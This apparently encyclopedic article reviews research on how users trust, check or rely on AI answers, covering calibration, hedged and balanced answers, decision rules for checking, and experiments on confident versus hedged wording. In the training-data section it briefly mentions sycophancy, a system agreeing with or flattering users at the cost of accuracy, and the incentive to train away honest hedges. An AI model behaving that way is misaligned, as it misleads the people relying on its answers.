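# Users' trust in AI answers and the cost of hedged or contested responses

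## What trust, reliance and hedging mean and how they are measured

Research on users' trust in AI answers studies whether people accept, check or reject what a chatbot or AI search tool tells them. It grew out of older work on autopilots and factory controls. Most of it now concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which write fluently on almost any question but are sometimes wrong. An answer can include a warning that it may be wrong, or show that people disagree on the matter. These signals may save readers from errors, but they also leave readers with more to decide. If users dislike the signals, developers have a reason to train models to leave them out.

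Suppose a resident asks an AI system whether her town should add fluoride to its drinking water. A plain answer, with no marker of certainty or uncertainty, would be "Yes, because fluoride reduces tooth decay." A hedged answer might be "Probably yes, but I'm not sure how much it still helps now that most toothpaste contains fluoride." A hedge is wording that marks a statement as uncertain. If she asks two systems, she might get a yes from one and a no from the other. A balanced answer gives the case for opposing sides without choosing between them. It might include supporters' argument that fluoridation means fewer cavities among children who rarely see a dentist, and opponents' objection to treating everybody's water without asking them.

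She can act on the plain answer at once, but if it is wrong, she will be wrong too. The hedge gives her a reason to read about toothpaste, but she may instead ignore the "probably" and treat the answer as a yes, or decide that an unsure system is no use to her. She cannot follow both of the conflicting answers, so she has to pick one (perhaps the one she already believed), find a third source or give up. The balanced answer helps her if she wanted to make up her own mind, but may seem evasive if she wanted advice. Abstention, where the system declines to answer or replies "I don't know", leaves her without an answer.

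### Trust, reliance and checking

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, and researchers usually measure it by how often the person's final decision matches the AI's. Checking means seeking evidence about an answer, for example by opening a source, running a search or asking the system to justify itself.

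Some researchers define trust as more an intention to act than an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. In *Trust Us*, which combines the two definitions, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Someone whose opinion of a chatbot stays the same may therefore act on its film recommendation but not on its advice about a drug dose.

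Factors besides risk also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, time and effort. For example, an operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on. People may also use an answer they doubt because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found a similar pattern among people who had encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. While 31% of participants described a significant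 loss of trust, only two reported using LLMs less as supporting tools. One participant had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as before.

Questionnaire answers only partly predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency.

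A change in trust also does not mean that people have learned when to rely on a system. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or structured information about the risks of using LLMs for health questions. The risk information lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI.

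Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated system makes claims with 80% confidence, 80% of them are true. Lee and See also apply the term to people's trust in a system, which may exceed what the system can do or fall short of it. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

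Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, point out that hedging and calibration are separate properties. A system that puts "probably" in front of every sentence hedges constantly, but its hedges don't help the reader tell its good answers from its bad ones. People also differ in how much confidence they think the same words convey. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes examples in which five people rated the confidence of a sentence from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" drew ratings from 45 to 65, and a sentence beginning "I'm positive" drew 85 to 95. A plain sentence about where two people first met drew 70 to 85. These are single examples with few raters, but they suggest that readers take a plain answer as fairly confident, however accurate the system is.

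### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that gets 70 right. The counts below are invented.

| | Person follows the AI | Person does not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
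| AI is right | 50 (appropriate) | 20 (underreliance) | 70 |
| AI is wrong | 20 (overreliance) | 10 (appropriate) | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

She follows 71% of the AI's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones, so she can barely tell them apart. She makes 20 errors of each kind and 60 correct decisions, but she would have made 70 by accepting every answer. Because her agreement rate is 70%, the same as the AI's accuracy, a researcher with only that figure might conclude that she relies on the AI about as much as she should. Someone who followed every right answer and no wrong one would have the same agreement rate and get every decision right.

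Overall rates of agreement or appropriate reliance can hide how people respond to wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave people LLM answers to hard medical questions. Those who saw no information about the model's uncertainty agreed with it about two thirds of the time overall, but 82% of the time when it was right and 47% when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An overall score can rise because people follow more advice, provided most of the advice is right.

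The table has a weakness of its own, since it counts agreement as reliance even where the person would have given the same answer unaided. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten scored people in roughly the way the table does, while another ten used a finer method that starts from the person's own first answer. The method yields two measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

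- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right. It is the number of switches to the AI's answer, divided by those switches plus the times the person stuck with the error.
- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. It is the number of times the person stood firm, divided by those times plus the times the person gave way.

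Suppose the person in the table had first answered alone. Of the 50 right AI answers she followed, 35 matched her own and 15 corrected a mistake. She refused another 20 corrections, so her relative AI reliance is 15 / (15 + 20), or 43%. Of the 20 wrong AI answers she followed, 12 matched her own mistake and 8 replaced a correct answer. She kept her correct answer the other 10 times the AI was wrong, so her relative self-reliance is 10 / (10 + 8), or 56%. The AI raised her score from 53 to 60, and the two measures separate the points she lost by refusing corrections from those she lost by giving up correct answers.

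### Three reasons for not giving one firm answer

All of these scores require a right answer, which the fluoride question shows can be missing for different reasons. The system may lack knowledge that somebody has, as when the waterworks knows how much fluoride the town's water already contains but the chatbot doesn't. The evidence may be unsettled, as when researchers disagree about how much fluoridated water helps people who brush with fluoride toothpaste. People's values may also differ, so two residents who agree on every fact about teeth can still vote differently because one puts children's health first and the other puts consent first. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because the facts are unsettled or their values differ.

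*U-Space* (2026), a study of how uncertainty arises inside language models, uses small arithmetic problems to separate some of these cases. In one, the handling fee needed to calculate a shipping charge was never recorded, so reasoning can't produce the total. In another, two vans hold 40 and 64 crates, and "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, so the answer is 30 or 48 depending on the van. The doubt in this second case comes from the question, and the most useful reply is to ask which van the user means.

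Disagreement over values differs from all of these. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) has several AI agents judge whether a platform should act on a post. If they reach different verdicts because they interpret the post differently, more context or a better model may resolve the disagreement. If their interpretations are compatible and their verdicts still differ, improving the model will not help, and somebody has to specify which values come first.

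A hedge suits missing knowledge and unsettled evidence, because it warns the reader that a fact may turn out otherwise. It works better when it specifies what is uncertain. A resident who reads "I don't know your town's fluoride level" can ask the waterworks, while one who reads "studies disagree" learns that a single search may not settle the matter. On a question of values, a hedge misleads. "Consent is probably less important than dental health" presents a choice as a fact still to be established. A balanced answer suits questions of values, but it misleads when the facts are settled, because it presents them as open. Linguists also distinguish hedging from balance. *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025), a scheme for labelling scientific prose, puts modal words such as "may" in one class and expressions of disagreement, such as "on the one hand", in another. Since many questions mix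 facts and values, a good answer about fluoride might hedge on the toothpaste and give both sides on consent.

### The advice-then-decision experiment

Most controlled studies use what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which the AI advises and the person decides. In the one-step version, the participant sees the advice along with the question. In the two-step version, the participant answers alone, then sees the advice and may revise. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used the two-step version, because researchers cannot observe a switch without a first answer. This version is somewhat less realistic, since people who consult a chatbot seldom write down their own answer beforehand.

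The medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues is a one-step example. Each of the 192 participants, none of whom worked in a medical occupation, read eight AI answers that the researchers had generated in advance, four right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or use a search panel beside it before choosing one of two options. The researchers recorded agreement with the AI, accuracy, time, link clicks and searches. They also asked participants how confident they were in the AI's answer and in their own, and at the end how much they trusted the system.

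One of these measures can change without the others. When the researchers shaded individual words in one version of the interface according to the model's uncertainty, agreement rose from 67% to 73%, but accuracy and participants' reported perceptions of the system did not change significantly. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed the rise in agreement, which researchers might have mistaken for an improvement if they had measured nothing else.

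Clicks and searches are the most direct evidence that people check answers, but they don't show whether the checking worked. One participant in the medical study reported verifying answers carefully and being very confident in them, but got half of the questions right, the score expected from guessing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates three steps: suspecting an answer, checking it (with or without finding the error) and relying on it. All 18 studies it compares examine reliance, six examine checking and only two examine suspicion. When reliance falls in such a study, it is often unclear whether people found the error or just became warier of all answers.

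Time is ambiguous too, because a slow reader may be careful or confused. Some studies therefore also measure cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, usually with self-report scales such as NASA-TLX, on which people rate demand, effort and frustration. Only five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured mental demand, so the effort an answer demands of its reader is less well documented than its effect on decisions.

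The design works poorly when nobody can judge whether the decision was right, as with much personal and moral advice. Even when a right answer exists, the user may be unable to recognise it. Zhou and colleagues argue that for people seeking health information, the practical decision often comes earlier, when they choose whether to take a particular need to an LLM. They measured trust and confidence in that decision instead of scoring reliance.

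### What each kind of evidence can show

Experimenters assign people to different answers at random, so they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the wording or display. But they observe that behaviour only in a study. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks with no bearing on their lives, and seven simulated the AI.

Conversation logs record people using AI for their own purposes. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. They sorted replies to checkable answers into accepting (carrying on), checking ("What is your source?") and challenging (disputing the answer or offering another). Checking and challenging together made up 28.7%. But the logs don't include clicks on sources, outside searches or later decisions. Someone who looks the answer up elsewhere, finds it false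 and never returns leaves no reply to classify. Comparisons within logs also cannot by themselves establish that hedging causes users to check, because a system may hedge most on the questions that users would have checked anyway.

Surveys reach people who never join an experiment or share a conversation, and they measure what those people report about themselves. The results depend heavily on wording. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted LLMs at least somewhat on topics such as health, elections and legal matters. Quinnipiac University's poll of Americans put trust at 21%, but another 49% chose "only some of the time", which brings the total to 70%. The two scales are not equivalent, but much of the apparent gap may come from which answers each report counts as trust.

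Researchers analyse training data to study how people influence AI systems. Preference data record which of two or more AI answers human raters preferred. Developers use these data to train a reward model, whose scores for answers then guide the AI system's training. Researchers can test whether raters or reward models give hedged answers lower scores or favour sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A rater's choice between two answers does not show how that person would act on either one when a decision depended on it. Developers' documents describe what a company intends its system to do and sometimes why it changed those intentions, but researchers need separate tests to check whether the system behaves that way.

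## Why a hedged or disputed answer costs the reader more

Checking an answer takes time, and if the answer turns out to be right, the reader has gained only reassurance. A sensible reader therefore decides what to check by weighing how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do and how long the check would take.

### When checking pays

Let p be the chance, as the reader sees it, that the answer is right. Let L be what she loses by acting on a wrong answer, and let c be the cost of a check that catches every error. If she accepts the answer unchecked, she expects to lose (1 − p) × L, because 1 − p is the chance that it is wrong. If she checks, she pays c and avoids that loss. Checking pays when

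(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose she asks a chatbot whether the library is open this evening. A wrong answer would waste ten minutes of walking, and looking up the opening hours takes one minute, so L = 10 and c = 1. If she thinks the chatbot is 95% likely to be right, she expects to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes by trusting it, less than the minute checking takes. If she thinks it is 80% likely to be right, she expects to lose 2 minutes and should check. At 90%, she expects to lose one minute either way.

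The break-even point depends on the stakes and on how good the check is. If a wrong answer would make the reader miss a flight and lose 500 minutes, a one-minute check would be worthwhile even if the answer were 99% likely to be right, because she would expect to lose 5 minutes without it. If her check finds only half of all errors, it saves her only half of the expected loss. In the library example at 80%, the check would then save her an average of one minute, which is as long as it takes.

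### What a hedge, a source and a conflict change

The table applies the rule to different answers about the library, using invented numbers. The last column shows how many minutes the reader expects to lose if she makes the better choice.

| Answer | p | Expected loss if she accepts | Cost of a check | Better choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | Accept | 0.5 |
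| Hedged | 0.80 | 2 | 1 | Check | 1 |
| Plain, with a link to the opening hours | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Check | 0.25 |
| Two conflicting answers, easy to check | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | Check | 1 |
| Two conflicting answers, hard to check | 0.50 | 5 | 6 | Guess | 5 |

A hedge lowers p if the reader takes it seriously. A hedge that specifies what is uncertain, such as the holiday hours, may also lower c a little.

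To her, the hedge seems to double the time the answer takes, from half a minute to a minute. But if the chatbot is right about such things only 80% of the time, the plain answer takes 2 minutes on average, including the time she loses to wrong answers without knowing it. The hedge therefore saves her a minute on average. She may still resent it, because she notices every minute she spends checking, and four times out of five the check only confirms what the chatbot said.

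A source lowers c. If a link lets her check in 15 seconds, checking is worthwhile even at 95%. Blanchard and colleagues contrast sources with explanations, which may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A source can have the same effect if its presence reassures her. If the link alone convinces her that the answer is 98% likely to be right, her expected loss falls to 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds. That is less than the time checking would take, so she has no reason to open the link. Biswas and Lin give the example of an assistant that attributes an application deadline to "the agency's official notice" without linking to the notice. Wording like this may raise p without lowering c.

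If one chatbot says the library is open until eight and another says it closed at six, at most one of them is right. A reader with no reason to favour either can give each no more than a 50% chance, so she would lose at least 5 minutes on average by picking one. That gives her more reason to check, but checking may also take longer, because she has to read both answers, see where they differ and find something that settles it. If that takes more time than she expects to lose by guessing, she does better to guess. A conflict can therefore lead to more checking or to less thought, depending on how hard it is to resolve.

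On a contested question such as fluoridation, the reader may have no way to check the answer, and where people's values differ there is no right answer, so p doesn't apply. A balanced answer then leaves the reader with the work of weighing the two sides.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar theory in five experiments with 731 people. They proposed that people weigh the effort and rewards of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI, often without being aware of it. Earlier studies had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and the researchers suspected this was because those explanations had not made the AI's answers any easier to check. For instance, judging an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question can take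 about as much effort as reading the passage.

Participants in the experiments saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of the right one. The researchers simulated the AI and, in most experiments, made it right exactly 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests had scored 83.5%, so participants had little general reason to prefer the AI's judgement to their own. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted line tracing the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake.

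When participants saw only the suggestion, they followed wrong advice more often in medium mazes (25 × 25 cells) than in easy ones (10 × 10). Highlighting the route made no clear difference in either. In hard mazes (50 × 50), where finding the way unaided takes much longer, participants followed wrong advice less often and were more accurate when the route was highlighted.

The form of the explanation also mattered. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the line with written directions such as "left, left, up, right", which participants had to map onto the maze one step at a time. They followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who got no explanation. In a later version, the line turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people seldom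 follow an AI they know is wrong.

In the fourth experiment, participants followed wrong advice less often when the payment for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the fifth, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an added explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to measure how much participants valued the explanation. Participants gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions. Nineteen credits were worth about two cents, so participants were paying for very small savings of effort.

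These results support the parts of the rule that concern c and L. They provide little evidence about p, because the researchers tried to keep trust constant by withholding the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback during the main task. A hedge works mainly by changing p, so its effect could be quite different.

Mazes are also unusually easy to check, since a line through a wall proves that the AI has made a mistake, while few sentences can be proved wrong just by reading them. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had started two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and ended the studies early. They suspect that even the longer, five-paragraph passages were too easy, since in one study at least 17 of the 57 people who read them without highlights mentioned skimming, scanning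 or searching. That explanation is plausible, but reading text is much closer than solving mazes to what chatbot users do, and the theory still lacks a positive result with reading tasks.

People may also dislike features that help them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which other researchers forced people to think, such as by delaying the AI's explanation. Overreliance fell, but participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

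### Why people may want one firm answer

Under the rule, doubt matters only because it leads to mistakes and checking. Psychologists have proposed that doubt is also unpleasant in itself. Need for closure is the desire for almost any definite answer over continued uncertainty. It is stronger in some people than in others, and tiredness or time pressure can increase it. A reader with a strong need for closure might be content with a plain, wrong answer but irritated by a fair, balanced one. Checking is also more unpleasant for her because it keeps the question open longer. But a hedge leaves the question open too, so if checking is quick, she may prefer to do it and settle the matter.

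Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In a thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on, although they have no reason to think the second is less likely to produce that colour. If readers treat advice in the same way, they should mind "I'm not sure" more than "there is a 57% chance", because only the percentage gives them odds. The preference has limits, since people who feel knowledgeable about a subject will often bet on their own judgement rather than on a lottery with the same odds.

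The kind of uncertainty may also matter. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a research review, works from the assumption that people dislike uncertainty when they have to make a choice. It suggests that they may dislike it most when the fact already exists and they don't know it, because the ignorance is then their own. They may be more comfortable acting when the facts have yet to be determined. On this view, a hedge about tonight's football result should bother a reader less than one about the library's opening hours.

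### How people judge unsure advisers

People who ask for advice often can't tell how much the adviser knows, so they may take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In two of them, an adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. If readers judge AI systems in this way, a confident tone makes them trust an answer more and check it less, whether or not the system is accurate.

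Confidence can also count against an adviser, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one of their two experiments, 103 participants compared a confident witness and an uncertain one who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the uncertain witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match, and then believe the witness whose confidence was justified.

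The findings about advisers and witnesses are compatible if people need to see mistakes before they can punish overconfidence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, similarly summarise earlier research as showing that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out who was right. AI users are often in that position. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on which vitamins to take may never learn that it was wrong. She could find out by checking, but she sees less reason to do so the more confident the answer sounds.

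*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found in experiments that people inclined to reflective thinking judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert with lower average confidence, as long as their confidence varied more between predictions. An AI system that hedges only some answers might likewise seem more expert.

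An adviser who sounds unsure may also be a different case from one who confidently gives uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people read advice taken from betting markets, then predicted the results of basketball or baseball games. The researchers varied how confident the adviser sounded and how certain the advice was, and participants rated qualities such as the adviser's competence and trustworthiness. The table shows how the wording affected the ratings.

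| Wording | Rating compared with a plain prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "I am very confident that ..." | Higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "I am 57% confident that ..." | About the same |
| "The Chicago Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "The two teams will score between 197 and 217 points" | No lower |

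People objected to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to percentages or ranges. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes "probably" as the one exception among the uncertain forms of advice. This is awkward for AI systems because "probably" is a common way to hedge.

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice. More than 80% chose an adviser who gave an approximate percentage over one who made a flat prediction. These results appear in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist who produces population projections for local councils. He had expected the opposite because the planners he works with usually want a single number.

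Uncertain advice may look better in sport than it does elsewhere. People know that the better team can lose, so an adviser who gives a 57% chance looks better informed than one who claims to know the result. But a chatbot that is 57% sure of a library's opening hours looks ignorant. Even so, Gaertig and Simmons found in 2023 that the results extend somewhat beyond sport. In their 12 experiments, 17,615 participants made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and then decided how far to use it, with a bonus for accuracy. The adviser was usually a statistical model. Some participants saw only its best guess, for example that two teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

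In the sports experiments, adding this range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice over their own forecast. The effect was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 experiments, though it was not always statistically significant. One of the 11 asked about existing facts, such as how many of 100 survey respondents preferred politics to sports.

So honest uncertainty does not necessarily make advice less persuasive, but it may not help people decide which advice to follow. Within each sports experiment, the range had the same width for every game, so participants could not use it to identify the weaker forecasts. The range's effect also did not depend on the quality of the advice, which the researchers had deliberately randomised in some cases.

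### Three predictions about hedged AI answers

This research suggests three ways people might respond when an AI system hedges. They might take the hedge as a sign of incompetence and trust the whole system less, as the confidence heuristic implies. They might follow the decision rule and check the hedged answers while accepting the plain ones. Or they might carry on as before, which can be reasonable. If the reader in the library example starts out 98% sure and a hedge lowers that to 93%, checking still isn't worthwhile.

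The three responses take different amounts of the reader's time. Suppose an AI system gives her 100 answers, and she again loses 10 minutes to each error and spends 1 minute on each check. The system states 80 of the answers plainly, and 95% of those are right. It hedges the other 20, of which 60% are right.

| Response to hedges | What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
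|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the whole system less | All 100 answers | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks where the system hedges | The 20 hedged answers | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Ignores hedges | Nothing | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Experimenters can tell these reactions apart by recording what people do with both plain and hedged answers. If hedges reduce trust in general, people should check or reject more answers of both kinds. If people use hedges to decide what to check, they should check only the hedged answers more often, and follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. If people ignore hedges, how often they check, follow or reject answers shouldn't change.

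The experimenters also have to decide which answers to hedge. If they hedge right and wrong answers equally often, they can measure a loss of trust, but they can't find out whether hedges help people catch errors, because the hedges don't indicate which answers are wrong. If the system in the example hedged all 100 answers, the reader would know at best that 88% of them are right and would have to check them all.

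## Experiments on confident and hedged wording

An experiment on hedging needs a baseline for how people treat unhedged answers. Unhedged answers from an AI are very persuasive, even on questions that many people would otherwise admit they can't answer.

### Plain answers and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get an answer from an AI model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash.

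The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. The questions were about details that seldom appear in online text, so a model trained on that text tends to make up an answer. For example, when asked what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the model answered a 2007 Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The second experiment replaced the live model with wrong answers it had given earlier, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last experiment also displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now show AI summaries.

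| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants who had the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right without it. They were also far more confident in experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence. When no money was at stake, their average rating was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for participants without AI.

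Having money at stake helped participants a little. They asked for the AI's advice less often (4.5 times out of six in experiment 3, compared with 5.3 for participants with no money at stake) and got more answers right when they had access to it. They also declined somewhat more often in experiment 3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this.

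Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, people with AI and money at stake answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 76% wrongly, which works out to an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI would have lost about 3 cents. But participants had no indication that the AI was bad at film details, and their main mistake was to overestimate it. Given that estimate, they may have weighed the risks sensibly, since someone who thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right should give it.

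The experiments don't show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers chose questions on which it would. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but often got the others right. The experiments also don't show how much of the effect comes from unhedged wording, since they compare AI answers with no AI answers. The researchers counted tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers, so the results don't distinguish participants who repeated the AI's suggestion with a question mark from those who were sure of it.

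### The confidence people read into an answer

People may take an AI to be confident even when it has not expressed any confidence. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested this in seven experiments with 506 people, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the two were equally accurate and fast. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46.

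The gap also appeared when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it. It was smaller, at 63 to 59, when participants had to say which of two countries had the larger population, and there was no overall difference when they had to name the emotion on a face. In another experiment, participants chose first and could change their choice after seeing advice. They changed it more often when they believed the advice came from an algorithm.

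Colombatto and Fleming showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the two equally accurate and asked participants to judge how confident each one seemed. The average confidence rating was 59 for the algorithm that had started out more accurate and 55 for the other. People therefore seem to infer confidence partly from how accurate they expect a system to be. They also rated faster choices as more confident, so a chatbot may seem confident simply because it replies within seconds.

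These machines' choices came from earlier human participants or from models of how people and a small image-recognition network performed. Participants saw each choice as a highlighted box rather than a written answer from a chatbot. The gap shrank as people watched more choices, but it didn't disappear.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) looked at systems that sometimes decline to answer. Participants thought correct answers sounded more confident than hallucinations, and hallucinations more confident than refusals. They did not think definite answers sounded more confident when they came from systems that sometimes refused than from a system that never did, even though refusals might suggest that a system answers only when it knows.

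In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them, and found that readers tended to be too confident. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making the answers more accurate. The first version of the study dates from January 2024, so the work began with models that are now several generations old.

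### Hedges in answers to medical questions

The most detailed test of hedges is by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In September 2023, 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people wouldn't know the answer to. They could use any source they liked. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups:

- One group saw plain answers from a fictional AI search engine.
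- Another saw the same answers, but half of them began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- In a third group, half of the answers began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".
- The last group had no AI.

The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, with small changes. Four were right and four were wrong. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge for each participant, so hedging did not indicate whether an answer was right.

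| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Reported searching the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |
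| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often, trust its answers less and get more questions right. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were too small to distinguish from chance. Neither kind of hedge changed how competent, honest and well-meaning people thought the system was. First-person hedges made people less keen to use it, though, and one participant described it as "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it".

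With first-person hedges, people's agreement with the AI fell by 6 percentage points and their accuracy rose by 9. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer lowers agreement and raises accuracy by the same amount, while rejecting a right answer lowers both. The extra rejections must therefore have been mostly of wrong answers, and there is no sign that people followed fewer right ones. This calculation is rough because the figures are statistical estimates, not raw counts. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also suggests that accuracy rose because people followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some.

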